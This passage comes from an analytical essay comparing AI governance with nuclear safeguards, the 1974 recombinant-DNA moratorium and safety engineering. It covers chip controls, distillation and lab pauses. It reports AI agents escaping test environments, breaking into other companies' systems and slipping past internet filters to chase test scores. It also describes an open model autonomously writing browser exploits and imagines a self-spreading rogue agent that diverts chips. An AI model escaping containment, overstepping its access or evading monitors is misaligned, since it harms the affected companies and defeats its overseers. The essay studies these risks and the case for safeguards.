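By 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, because 29 more days had passed without a better open model. The research group Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a longer lag for cybersecurity alone, though that was before K3.1 Pro's weights were released. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts the lag at four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with secret ones, perhaps because some developers of open models train for the public tests.

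These lags mostly reflect how long rivals take to produce a comparable first copy, not how fast a model can be copied. Moonshot's lag was 64 days, for example, but it trained its own model. If someone leaked the file of a leading closed model, the lag could disappear within hours. The lag also gives closed developers a few months to charge high prices, which partly solves Arrow's problem. The newsletter Interconnects argues that open models are permanently catching up because the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, and many customers still pay for those models.

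### Copying the ability without the file

A rival can also copy much of what a model does without access to its weights. In distillation, a developer asks a strong model many questions and trains another model to produce similar answers. The developer needs access to the strong model's answers, which any paying customer has. The phone-directory company did something comparable when it typed in listings it could not get as a database.

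The Chinese company DeepSeek tested how well smaller models can learn from a larger one in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It collected about 800,000 training examples, most of them worked solutions from its large R1 model, and trained smaller existing models on them. On problems from a difficult American mathematics competition, a 32-billion-parameter model trained this way solved 72.6 percent, close to R1's 79.8 percent. When DeepSeek instead trained the same small model by trial and error, without R1's solutions, the model solved 47 percent and the training took more computing power.

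The data for distillation can be cheap. If each of 800,000 answers were 5,000 tokens long, the whole set would cost $40,000 at $10 per million tokens. But the student in DeepSeek's experiment was already a capable model that another company had paid to train, and a student learns only what appears in the teacher's answers to the questions chosen. Distillation therefore lowers the cost of catching up but does not eliminate it.

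Distillation also produces models that ordinary people can run. When enthusiasts installed DeepSeek-R1 at home in 2025, most ran small distilled versions, according to 爱范儿, and a single Mac mini can handle the ones with 7 or 14 billion parameters. As with earlier software, the people who receive these smaller models already own a machine that can run them.

Distillation weakens any plan that relies only on guarding the weights. A company can keep the weights file secret, but it has to show the model's answers to customers to make money. It can forbid customers to train competing models on those answers and watch for suspicious patterns of use, but both are harder than protecting one file.

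### When the copy can work

A copy of a word processor produces nothing until someone uses it. A firm that bought 1,000 licences still needed 1,000 typists to do the typing of 1,000 people, so however cheap the copies became, the supply of users limited what they could produce. In Romer's terms, copying let more people use the same design, but labour remained a rival input that the firm had to hire.

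An AI agent supplies some of that labour itself. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* describes a model that can program for long sessions with little human oversight. An early version did most of the team's work on kernels, the low-level programs that make chips run efficiently. If one copy can do a job, a second copy can do another job at the same time without further training.

Computing power sets the limit. If C is the available computing power and c is the amount one agent needs to work at full speed, the number of agents is

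N = C / c.

A cluster of 6,000 of the chips in the earlier example would finish that training run in about 87 days, and its owner could then use the same chips to run the model. Producing a token takes about two operations per active parameter, or 2 × 10¹¹ here. Chips usually generate text less efficiently than they train, so suppose each runs at a tenth of its training speed, or 4 × 10¹³ operations per second. Each chip could then produce 200 tokens per second, enough for four agents writing 50 tokens per second each, and the whole cluster could run 24,000 agents. Doubling the number of chips would add another 24,000, but making more copies of the model file without adding chips would not allow any more agents to run at that speed.

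The places with the most chips therefore have the most to gain from a new model, whoever trained it. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. They also find that the amount added each quarter has been doubling every nine months. Chips are physical goods that governments can count and restrict, so controlling them is more promising than controlling the model file.

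The value of each copy depends on what it can do without help. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that researchers gave six models 11 realistic tasks from work at Epoch AI and concluded that AI could not yet automate the organisation's jobs. If people have to find and correct an agent's mistakes, 24,000 copies create a great deal of checking, and human labour is again the limit.

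Some harmful uses need neither many copies nor much supervision. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) describes a controlled test in which GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, studied security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. Working autonomously, the model turned the fixes into attacks that worked against six versions of the browser, at about $1,000 each. A stolen or downloaded hacking tool used to be of little use to someone without the skill to use it, but here the model supplied the skill. Large models are too expensive for most people to run at home, but the cost here was less than the price of many laptops. A company that hosts GLM-5.3 can refuse such a request, but a person can avoid that refusal by renting chips and running the public weights on them.

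## The case from nuclear technology for controlling scarce inputs

People who compare AI with nuclear technology base their case on the fact that an AI model can cross a border as a file but needs physical chips to run. Both technologies are dual-use, meaning that people can use them for beneficial or seriously harmful ends. Nuclear physics made possible both power plants and the bomb that destroyed Hiroshima, and a model that finds software flaws can help people repair them or exploit them. Governments could not eliminate the knowledge of how a bomb works, but they have had some success in controlling the materials needed to make one. On this view, they could govern AI in a similar way by controlling chips.

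### Counting kilograms

A nuclear weapon needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and both are hard to make. Only 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind useful in weapons, according to the Arms Control Center. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which behaves the same way in chemical reactions and is only about 1 percent heavier. Separating the two usually takes a plant with thousands of centrifuges. Plutonium hardly exists in nature, so a state has to produce it in a reactor and extract it from intensely radioactive spent fuel.

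These materials also suit bookkeeping because a kilogram of plutonium can be in only one warhead at a time, and a reactor or an explosion uses material up. Inspectors can measure what is there by its radiation, and can often find stray particles by swabbing buildings where someone has handled it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites, keeps material on its books until it is used up, too diluted to use or practically irrecoverable.

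The International Atomic Energy Agency measures nuclear material in "significant quantities". One significant quantity is roughly the amount at which it can no longer rule out that a state could make a bomb, allowing for losses in processing.

| Material | One significant quantity |
|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg |
| Uranium with 20% or more uranium-235 | 25 kg of uranium-235 |
| Uranium with less than 20% uranium-235 | 75 kg of uranium-235 |
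| Natural uranium | 10 tonnes |

Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, explains that these figures determine how often inspectors visit, because a state must not be able to remove one significant quantity between visits. If the agency lowered the plutonium figure to 4 kg, which the US Department of Energy uses, inspectors would need to visit about twice as often, and the agency is already short of money. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* repeats a proposal for a much larger cut from the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, which would divide the figures for plutonium and highly enriched uranium by about eight.

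Inspectors cannot stop a government from taking nuclear material. In the 2022 edition of its safeguards glossary, the IAEA says it expects the risk of early detection to deter states from doing so.

### Nine nuclear states

In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had them by 1968, when the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature. The encyclopedia entry *Weapon-Grade Plutonium and Uranium, Tracking* records that India, Israel and Pakistan stayed outside the treaty and built their own. North Korea joined the treaty, later withdrew, and tested a bomb in 2006. As far as anyone knows, no terrorist group has built one.

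Controls on material only partly explain why more countries have not built a bomb. Many that could have built one had allies who promised to defend them, or decided they were safer without one. The controls also had a serious gap, because inspectors used to concentrate on sites that governments had declared. In the early 1990s, they learned that some states, including Iraq, had been working with undeclared material elsewhere. According to the IAEA, this led it to check whether a state's declaration was complete as well as correct, and to adopt a model agreement in 1997 that obliges states to disclose more. The record suggests that the need for scarce materials makes a bomb slow, expensive and risky to build, but it has not stopped every government determined to have one.

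### Chips in place of uranium

The most advanced chips are also hard to make. Even AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) describes a supply chain with very few firms. TSMC in Taiwan dominates production, the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that TSMC depends on, and Nvidia dominates chip design.

Chips are countable too, and large numbers of them are hard to hide. Suppose a developer wants to train a model with 10²⁶ operations, on chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. The job takes

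10²⁶ / (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds.

To finish in 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, the developer needs about 29,000 chips. At 0.7 kilowatts each, the chips would draw about 20 megawatts, not counting cooling, which is enough that the local electricity company would certainly know about them.

The plutonium in a bomb stays there until the bomb explodes, so a government that tracks all its plutonium also tracks its bombs. A trained model is not tied to the chips it was trained on, and the developer can start training another model on them the next day. Controlling chips can therefore limit how many large models people train and run, but an inventory of chips does not show who has a copy of an existing model.

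Inspectors would also find it hard to tell what a chip is being used for. Uranium enriched to 90 percent has few civil uses, so finding it unexpectedly is good reason to worry, but the same AI chips can answer customers' questions in the morning and train a more dangerous model in the afternoon. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies regularly disclose how they divide their computing power and that independent auditors check these reports. In their illustrative example, a company spends 64 percent of its computing power on research into more capable models. They would cap that share at 15 percent from January 2027, which they estimate would delay a runaway cycle of AI-driven AI research by a year. This resembles the accounting for nuclear material, but the auditors would have to establish what the chips were computing, which is harder than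 measuring an amount of plutonium.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) take the nuclear comparison further than most. Their plan has three parts: deterrence between great powers, nonproliferation to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and small hostile states, and competitiveness, which includes making chips at home.

To limit proliferation, the plan would treat chips much as states treat fissile material. Governments would monitor shipments, keep inventories and require features that report a chip's location. Because thieves could copy a model without touching a chip, the plan also calls for better protection of model weights. AI companies would block malicious requests, as firms that make DNA to order can screen for known pathogens.

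The deterrence part starts from mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return. Hendrycks and colleagues call their counterpart Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. A state that races to build superintelligence endangers its rivals whether it succeeds and gains power over them or loses control of the system and puts everyone at risk. Its rivals therefore have reason to stop the project, and they could do so with anything from a cyberattack that spoils a training run to a missile strike on the data centre. A state that expects this will hold back. Hendrycks and colleagues think the great powers are already in roughly this position. To keep it stable, they recommend that states make clear in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and let others see some of what happens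 inside.

*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states deter rivals from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage their projects. It prefers this to a voluntary halt because, without a way to verify the halt, each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. But MAIM needs good information too. Mutual assured destruction deters states from using weapons they already have, and nobody could overlook a large nuclear attack. MAIM is meant to deter development, so rivals would have to judge from outside when a training run had become a bid for dominance. If they judged wrongly, they might attack a project that threatened nobody, or wait too long to stop a dangerous one.

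Attempts to stop a bomb programme before it succeeds are a closer precedent, and their record is mixed. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It did not attack, and China tested a bomb in 1964. The Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iran's nuclear facilities around 2010, yet in June 2025 Israel and the United States thought it necessary to bomb Iranian nuclear sites. These cases suggest that sabotage can delay a programme, but they give less reason to expect a stable standoff in which nobody dares to start one.

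### Two models withdrawn

In June 2026 the American government used export controls, a standard tool of nonproliferation, on AI models themselves. ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) reports that on 12 June Anthropic received a directive to prevent foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and took both models offline to comply. Anthropic had released Fable widely that week, but had already restricted access to Mythos, the more advanced model, for fear of cyberattacks.

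Anthropic said the directive did not specify the security concern, and called the affair a misunderstanding. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process, set out in law and based on technical facts. Only ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an order for government vetting of advanced models, which was voluntary for developers. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

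The episode is strong evidence that a government can make a private company withdraw a model within hours, but much weaker evidence that governments can control AI through its inputs. The order concerned access to finished models, and it worked because one known company ran them on machines it controlled. A similar order would not have worked on open-weight models.

### Where the comparison is weakest

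AI Frontiers argues that AI lacks the sharp threshold that nuclear weapons have. A state either has a bomb or does not, and even an old, crude bomb changes how other states treat its owner. A slightly better AI model is usually only slightly more useful, so inspectors have no obvious point at which to step in.

Nuclear rules also had to draw lines through continuous quantities. Nothing changes suddenly when enrichment passes 20 percent, for instance. Röhrlich, a historian of the IAEA, writes in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that most proliferation crises were about where the line between peaceful and dangerous uses lay. Governments settled that through long technical and political negotiation. They could presumably negotiate a line for AI too, so the lack of a natural threshold makes control harder but not impossible.

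AI's wide civilian use is a more serious problem. Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, and few businesses need enriched uranium, but businesses in almost every industry have a use for AI. Strict limits on chips would therefore cost the economy far more, and smugglers would have far more potential customers. AI Frontiers cites reports of large-scale smuggling of advanced Nvidia chips into China, and predicts that Chinese firms will eventually learn to make comparable chips, partly because export controls give them a reason to. If so, controls can delay a large country's access to advanced chips but cannot prevent it permanently.

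Private companies also lead AI development, whereas states held most of the risky nuclear technology when they designed the IAEA in the 1950s. Companies profit from selling AI as widely as they can, and they can lobby against limits. But authorities can locate a company, and it must obey the law where it operates, which is partly why the June directive took effect so fast.

### A threshold that keeps shrinking

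Even if chips stayed as scarce as uranium, controlling them would achieve less each year if developers needed fewer of them for the same result. Developers do need fewer, because they keep finding better ways to train models. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast this happens. They used results from 38 tests to place 179 models on a single scale of capability, and then assumed that

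C = k ln F + b,

where C is a model's capability, F is the number of operations in its training, k is how strongly capability depends on computation, and b is the quality of the algorithms. If b rises by Δb in a year, developers can reach the same capability with e^(Δb/k) times fewer operations. To estimate k, Ho and colleagues compared large and small models that Meta had trained with the same recipe, and got 0.168. Among leading models b rose by 0.297 a year, so the yearly gain in efficiency is

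e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6.

After two years at this rate, a task that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need 10²⁶/36, or about 3 × 10²⁴. The developer in the earlier example would then need about 800 chips instead of 29,000. Those 800 chips would draw less than 0.6 megawatts, which is far easier to hide.

The estimate of six is very uncertain. Different families of Meta's models gave different values of k, and the plausible range for the yearly gain runs from 1 (no progress) to 50. An earlier estimate, cited in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), was about 3. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found a 44-fold gain on one image-recognition task between 2012 and 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year.

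| Yearly gain in efficiency | Operations needed after two years | Chips for a 100-day run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no gain) | 10²⁶ | 29,000 |
| 1.7 | 3.5 × 10²⁵ | 10,000 |
| 3 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3,200 |
| 6 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 800 |
| 50 | 4 × 10²² | 12 |

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that many new methods help large training runs much more than small ones. Someone with 800 chips may therefore gain less from a new method than a leading company measures on its largest models.

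Still, nuclear inspectors have never faced change this fast. The IAEA still uses uranium thresholds that date from 1980 or earlier. Critics say the thresholds for weapons material are about eight times too high. If the efficiency of AI training grows sixfold a year, a training threshold that was right at first would be eight times too high after 14 months.

Anthropic's own figures suggest that this problem already exists. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) presents data on how the company's models have improved. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set performance records, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. He attributes this to rapid algorithmic progress and considers training computation an inadequate guide to what a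 model can do. A rule that applied only above 10²⁶ operations, the reporting threshold in a 2023 American executive order (since revoked), would have missed most of these models.

The figures started an argument about treaties that rely on monitoring chips. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the pseudonymous forum user backslashN called them really bad news for such treaties, since unmonitored clusters might soon be large enough to be dangerous. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" models need not include the strongest ones. He guessed that a model at the level of Fable 5 would still take about 10²⁶ operations with the newest methods.

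Leading developers still want more chips. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. A country with more chips can use each new algorithm on a larger scale than its rivals, so chip controls may keep a rival behind for years. They are much less suited to preventing anyone from acquiring a particular dangerous ability, because the number of chips it requires falls sixfold every year. Nuclear safeguards have this second aim, and they can pursue it because the amount of plutonium a bomb requires does not fall at that rate.

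Kaplan's alternative is to measure models rather than inputs. According to Radar Digital, the proposal would test what finished models can do, whether they can evade monitoring, and how much of the work of building new AI systems they do. Independent evaluators would have access to the companies' internal processes. These tests would not go out of date as algorithms improved, but evaluators could apply them only to developers they knew about.

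### Who decides

Safeguards and deterrence both work by influencing decision-makers. An official considering diverting plutonium may fear that inspectors will notice, and a president considering a race to superintelligence may fear an attack on the data centres. In each case the person can call off the project, and the material will not continue it alone because it has no plans of its own.

An AI system with enough autonomy could keep operating without human control. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine that someone releases a capable agent with instructions to survive and spread. It steals money online, as North Korea has done, and copies itself to data centres in many places. Threats would then have no obvious target, because the person who released the agent may be unable to recall it and the countries where it runs may be its victims. Early attempts to set such an agent loose, such as one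 called ChaosGPT, achieved nothing. If a later one succeeded, MAIM would be of little use, because it works by discouraging governments from starting reckless projects and the agent would already be out of their control.

For the IAEA, diversion generally means that a state takes nuclear material out of peaceful use. An autonomous AI agent with legitimate access to a company's chips could also divert some of them to a goal of its own, without anyone at the company deciding to break a rule. Inspectors counting the chips would not detect this, because every chip would still be in place.

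A runaway agent would still need chips. If governments knew where most large clusters were, they would have a better chance of finding the agent and cutting it off.

But agents can also do research. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that improving algorithms is largely intellectual work, which AI may automate relatively early. Agents on a fully monitored cluster could then discover, without exceeding any limit the inspectors had set, a method that let an unmonitored cluster train the same model with a fraction of the chips. The inspectors would have to lower their threshold, but they might not know they needed to, because a new algorithm is much easier to hide than a centrifuge plant.

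## The case from biotechnology for restraint by researchers

In 1974, leading biologists stopped some of their own genetic engineering experiments before the work had harmed anyone, and they agreed on precautions before they resumed. Nuclear safeguards, by contrast, came only after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The biologists' pause is the most encouraging precedent for people who want AI developers to restrain themselves. It applies to AI if developers can also recognise a danger early, agree on it and wait without serious loss.

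### From the 1974 letter to the guidelines

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and put the result, called recombinant DNA, into bacteria that would copy it. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to do this with DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents. The obvious host was *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other scientists asked what would happen if the altered bacteria got into people, and Berg postponed the experiment.

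In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new toxins or new antibiotic resistance, and joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. The signatories included some of the people best able to do this work. They could not enforce the request, but Berg, quoted by Vermeer, later judged that academic and industrial laboratories had observed it universally.

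About 140 people, mostly scientists but also lawyers, journalists and officials, met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 to decide what should happen next. They agreed that most experiments could resume with precautions that matched the estimated risk, but that a few of the most dangerous should wait. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, issued detailed guidelines along these lines.

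The guidelines combined two kinds of containment. Physical containment keeps an organism inside the laboratory, and the NIH graded it from P1 to P4. American health agencies later adopted a similar scale, the biosafety levels, for work with microbes in general.

| Biosafety level | Typical microbe | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmless strains of *E. coli* | Open benches, ordinary hygiene |
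| 2 | *Salmonella* | Restricted access, ventilated cabinets for work that makes droplets |
| 3 | Tuberculosis bacterium | Inward airflow, double doors, cabinets for all open work |
| 4 | Ebola virus | Sealed suits or sealed cabinets, filtered exhaust air |

Biological containment means weakening the organism so that it dies if it gets out. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist in Alabama, bred a strain of *E. coli* that could not build its cell wall without a chemical that the laboratory supplied, and that bile salts killed. For riskier experiments the NIH required a strain of which no more than one cell in 100 million survived in tests that imitated an escape. For a spill of N cells,

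survivors = N × 10⁻⁸.

A millilitre of dense culture holds about 10⁹ cells, so spilling it would leave about 10 alive. Spilling a 10-litre vat, which holds 10¹³ cells, could leave 100,000 alive, which helps explain why the guidelines put special limits on cultures larger than 10 litres.

Researchers then tested whether the danger was real. In the late 1970s a team at the NIH put DNA from polyoma, a virus that infects mice very easily, into weakened *E. coli*. They fed the bacteria to some mice and injected them into others, and the mice did not become infected. Other work suggested that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* could hardly survive in the human gut. The NIH began to relax its rules in 1979, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed no more than basic precautions.

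James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, came to regard the moratorium as a mistake. The later relaxation of the rules suggests that the signatories had overestimated the risks. But they could not have known that in 1974, and the moratorium delayed their work by only months.

### Why the moratorium held

Few laboratories could do the experiments in 1974, and their leaders mostly knew one another. The NIH paid for much of the work, so an American researcher who ignored its guidelines risked losing funding. There was little commercial pressure. The *Summary statement of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules* says that the techniques had no practical application yet, and Genentech, the first company to build a business on them, opened only in 1976. Researchers could also test the hazard with small experiments, since a few cages of mice were enough to show whether the bacteria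 caused infections. Vermeer adds that the discussion stayed on technical safety, where agreement is easier than on ethics.

The Soviet case shows how much depended on these conditions. Five Soviet scientists attended Asilomar and joined the consensus. Around the same time, their government was secretly expanding a biological weapons programme that eventually employed tens of thousands of people and used genetic engineering to make microbes resist antibiotics. The Soviet Union had signed the 1972 treaty banning such weapons, but it did not provide for inspections. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and for more than a decade officials blamed contaminated meat.

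In the Soviet programme, the funder's leverage worked against restraint, because the state paid scientists to make microbes more dangerous. Secrecy also cut them off from colleagues who might have objected. Vermeer classes recombinant DNA as a technology without dual uses, and deliberately leaves weapons aside. That fairly describes the discussion at Asilomar, but anyone applying the precedent to AI cannot leave weapons aside, because governments already want AI for military purposes.

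Restraint has also failed in open science. In 2015 researchers called for a moratorium on changing the DNA of human embryos in ways that children would inherit. Three years later a Chinese scientist announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies. He had broken Chinese regulations and later went to prison, but other researchers had known of the project and not stopped it. Vermeer points out that by then the field was larger, companies had more at stake and the disagreements were partly ethical.

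Biologists have so far had more success with mirror bacteria, a danger that does not exist yet. Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but known organisms build their proteins and DNA almost entirely from one form of each building block. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. In December 2024, Adamala and 37 other scientists warned in *Confronting risks of mirror life* that such a bacterium might infect people, animals and plants while escaping much of their immune defences, which recognise microbes partly by molecular shape. Viruses that kill ordinary bacteria would probably not affect it either.

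Some of these scientists had been working towards mirror cells themselves. The group recommended that nobody build mirror bacteria, and that funders refuse to pay for attempts, unless strong evidence shows that the bacteria would be safe. They estimated that success was at least a decade away. Stopping this early sacrifices relatively little, and no industry depends on living mirror bacteria. Work on separate mirror molecules, which might make long-lasting drugs, can continue. The warning therefore closely resembles the 1974 letter, but it has not yet been tested on researchers who could build a mirror bacterium within a year.

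### Biosafety levels for AI

Anthropic modelled part of its safety policy on the biosafety scale. In 2023 it defined AI Safety Levels, which require stricter safeguards as models become capable of more harm. Level 2 covered the models of the time. Level 3 covers models that could substantially help someone cause a catastrophe, for instance with a biological weapon, and requires better protection of model weights and stronger barriers to misuse. Anthropic first applied level 3 safeguards in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that they were necessary.

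A laboratory that orders a tuberculosis sample knows the right safety level in advance, because doctors have watched that bacterium infect people for more than a century. A new AI model has no such history, so its developer has to infer the level from tests, which can miss an ability. The developer usually runs these tests on a model it has already at least partly trained.

Enforcement is also weaker for AI. An American laboratory that breaks the biosafety rules can lose public funding, whereas Anthropic wrote its own safety policy and can rewrite it. The 2023 version committed the company to pause if its models became too capable for its safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped that commitment, arguing that pausing would do little good while competitors continued.

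### OpenAI's two pauses

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a closed test environment and broken into the systems of at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the agents were trying to raise their scores on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI immediately suspended many research runs in which models could execute code or reach the internet.

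OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) announced that the company had also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful actions, for two weeks on the models it planned to release next. Besides the break-ins, it cited early evidence that its forthcoming model Astra might cross the "Critical" threshold for hacking ability in OpenAI's safety framework. OpenAI used the time to strengthen its test environments and extend its monitoring, which it estimated would add roughly 20 percent to the computing needed to run the monitored models. It kept its largest planned training run on hold while it studied smaller ones.

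A second pause followed within weeks. On 20 September an agent in training was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the filtering of internet addresses and used it to contact a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its safety case had assumed the model could not reach the live internet. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models.

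Training resumed on 1 October. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* reports that monitoring detected the September agent in under 15 minutes, but that the run continued for about two and a half hours. During the pause, OpenAI had its own agents attack its defences, and they found flaws its staff had not known about. The company fixed the flaws and moved all reinforcement learning for its frontier models to an offline copy of the web.

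OpenAI's pauses resemble the 1974 moratorium in that the people doing the work stopped voluntarily, gave something up and restarted with stronger containment. But they lack most of the features that made the moratorium effective. Berg and his colleagues acted on a hypothetical danger, while OpenAI acted after its agents had broken into other companies' systems. The 1974 request applied to a whole field for about seven months, whereas OpenAI's pauses applied to one company for days or weeks, and the company itself decided when it was safe to resume.

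OpenAI's competitors did not join its pause the way Berg's had joined his. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic said its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that would require such a pause. By late September Anthropic had suspended non-essential training and moved about 150 engineers to security and reliability work, according to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). It did so after its own models escaped during outside tests, so each company was responding mainly to its own accidents.

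Restraint should still be easier for AI in one respect, because only a handful of companies lead the field. But those companies answer to investors and customers rather than to a public funder, and a company that pauses alone may lose business to the others. Axios calls this a prisoner's dilemma, in which all of them might prefer that everyone slow down, yet each does better by continuing, whatever the rest do.

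The closest AI counterpart to the 1974 letter is a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories asked the US government in July to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. Berg's group asked colleagues to stop certain experiments immediately, while the AI workers asked for a way to slow down later, which makes sense if no company trusts its rivals to stop.

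Even so, opinion inside the companies had changed a great deal. When an open letter called for a six-month pause in 2023, many of its signatories ignored it. Vermeer thought at the time that a moratorium would fail without agreement on the risks, but that a shocking incident might change this. The July break-ins seem to have had some of that effect, though less on the government. In September President Trump agreed with President Xi to share information about AI dangers, but *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) also reports him saying that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

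OpenAI has since proposed common thresholds at which every developer would have to show adequate safeguards before going further. This would resemble Asilomar more closely than a pause by any single company would, but *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that the proposal leaves open where the first threshold would be and how a developer would qualify to proceed.

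### A weakened agent

Running AI systems in closed environments is a form of physical containment. It is harder to find an AI counterpart to Curtiss's bacterium, which could not survive outside the laboratory even if it escaped.

One candidate is dependence on hardware. A large model cannot run without specialised chips, and a developer could encrypt the weights so that they work only on its own machines. This would make a stolen or escaped copy much less useful. But the agent in the September incident sent messages out from OpenAI's machines without needing to move its weights, whereas a bacterium has to leave the laboratory to infect anyone outside.

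Another option is to remove the abilities or tendencies that make escape likely. But Moonshot found with Kimi K3.1 Pro that it is hard to remove hacking skill from a model that has to be good at programming. Biologists did not face this trade-off, because a bacterium that cannot survive in a gut can still copy DNA well in a flask. Developers can also train a model to have no tendency to escape, or at least to behave as if it had none. According to 北京商报, OpenAI's training already penalised this kind of escape when the September agent got out. The company decided to abandon that run and start a new one with further corrections.

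Curtiss's bacteria also could not look for a way around their weakness. A chance mutation might have restored a lost function, but he could measure how often that happened. An AI agent, by contrast, can try one route, see why it failed and choose another. OpenAI has reported that its earlier models stopped when they reached the limits of a closed environment, while a newer one often kept trying to get past them.

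That change also limits what small experiments can show. Tests on the earlier models would have wrongly suggested that the barriers were adequate for the next one. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* acknowledges that new complexity at each level of capability makes it hard to argue for safety as rigorously as aviation or nuclear power does. Smaller training runs can still expose faults in the monitoring, or a reward that encourages cheating, but they are weak evidence that a more capable model will stay within the same limits.

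A developer can instead test the capable model itself, briefly and under tight control, much as the NIH team tested the virus DNA it was worried about. But to learn how dangerous a model could be, the developer has to let it attempt dangerous tasks. The July break-ins began in such a test. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full hacking ability, and the models used it against the barriers around the test. The polyoma experiment carried far less risk of this kind because the bacteria had been weakened before they were given to mice.

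## The case from safety engineering for making AI reliable

Airline passengers were about one-fortieth as likely to die on a flight in the early 2020s as around 1970. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra (2024), in *Airline safety: Still getting better?*, count one death for every 350,000 passenger boardings in 1968–1977, one for every 1.3 million in 1988–1997 and one for every 13.7 million in 2018–2022. Airliners became much more complicated over the same period.

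Airliners became safer through several practices, not a single invention. Engineers added backups, estimated which failures were most likely, investigated accidents and showed regulators evidence that new designs were safe. Nuclear engineers use much the same methods, which aren't specific to either field. The optimistic case is that these methods can make AI reliable too. This depends on engineers finding and removing the ways a system can fail faster than changes to the system create new ones, as they did with airliners for fifty years.

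This comparison carries over a method rather than a prediction. In *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?*, Ratti and Zuchowski (2026) call this a generative analogy, because it suggests a research strategy that worked on one problem and might work on a similar one. Their example is medicine, where doctors often prescribe a drug before anyone knows how it works, because clinical trials have shown that it works. AI models are similarly opaque. If comparable trials can show that a model is dependable, its developers do not need to understand everything inside it first.

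### Barriers that fail together

In most power reactors, the fuel sits in metal tubes inside a steel vessel inside a containment building. Radioactive material has to get past all three to reach the public. Engineers call this defence in depth, and its value depends on whether the barriers fail separately.

Suppose each of three barriers fails once in 100 demands. If the failures are independent, all three fail together with probability

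0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001,

or once in a million demands. Now suppose that a tenth of each barrier's failures come from a cause that disables every barrier at once. Reliability engineers write that fraction as β. With q for the failure rate of one barrier and n for the number of barriers,

P(all fail) ≈ βq + ((1 − β)q)ⁿ.

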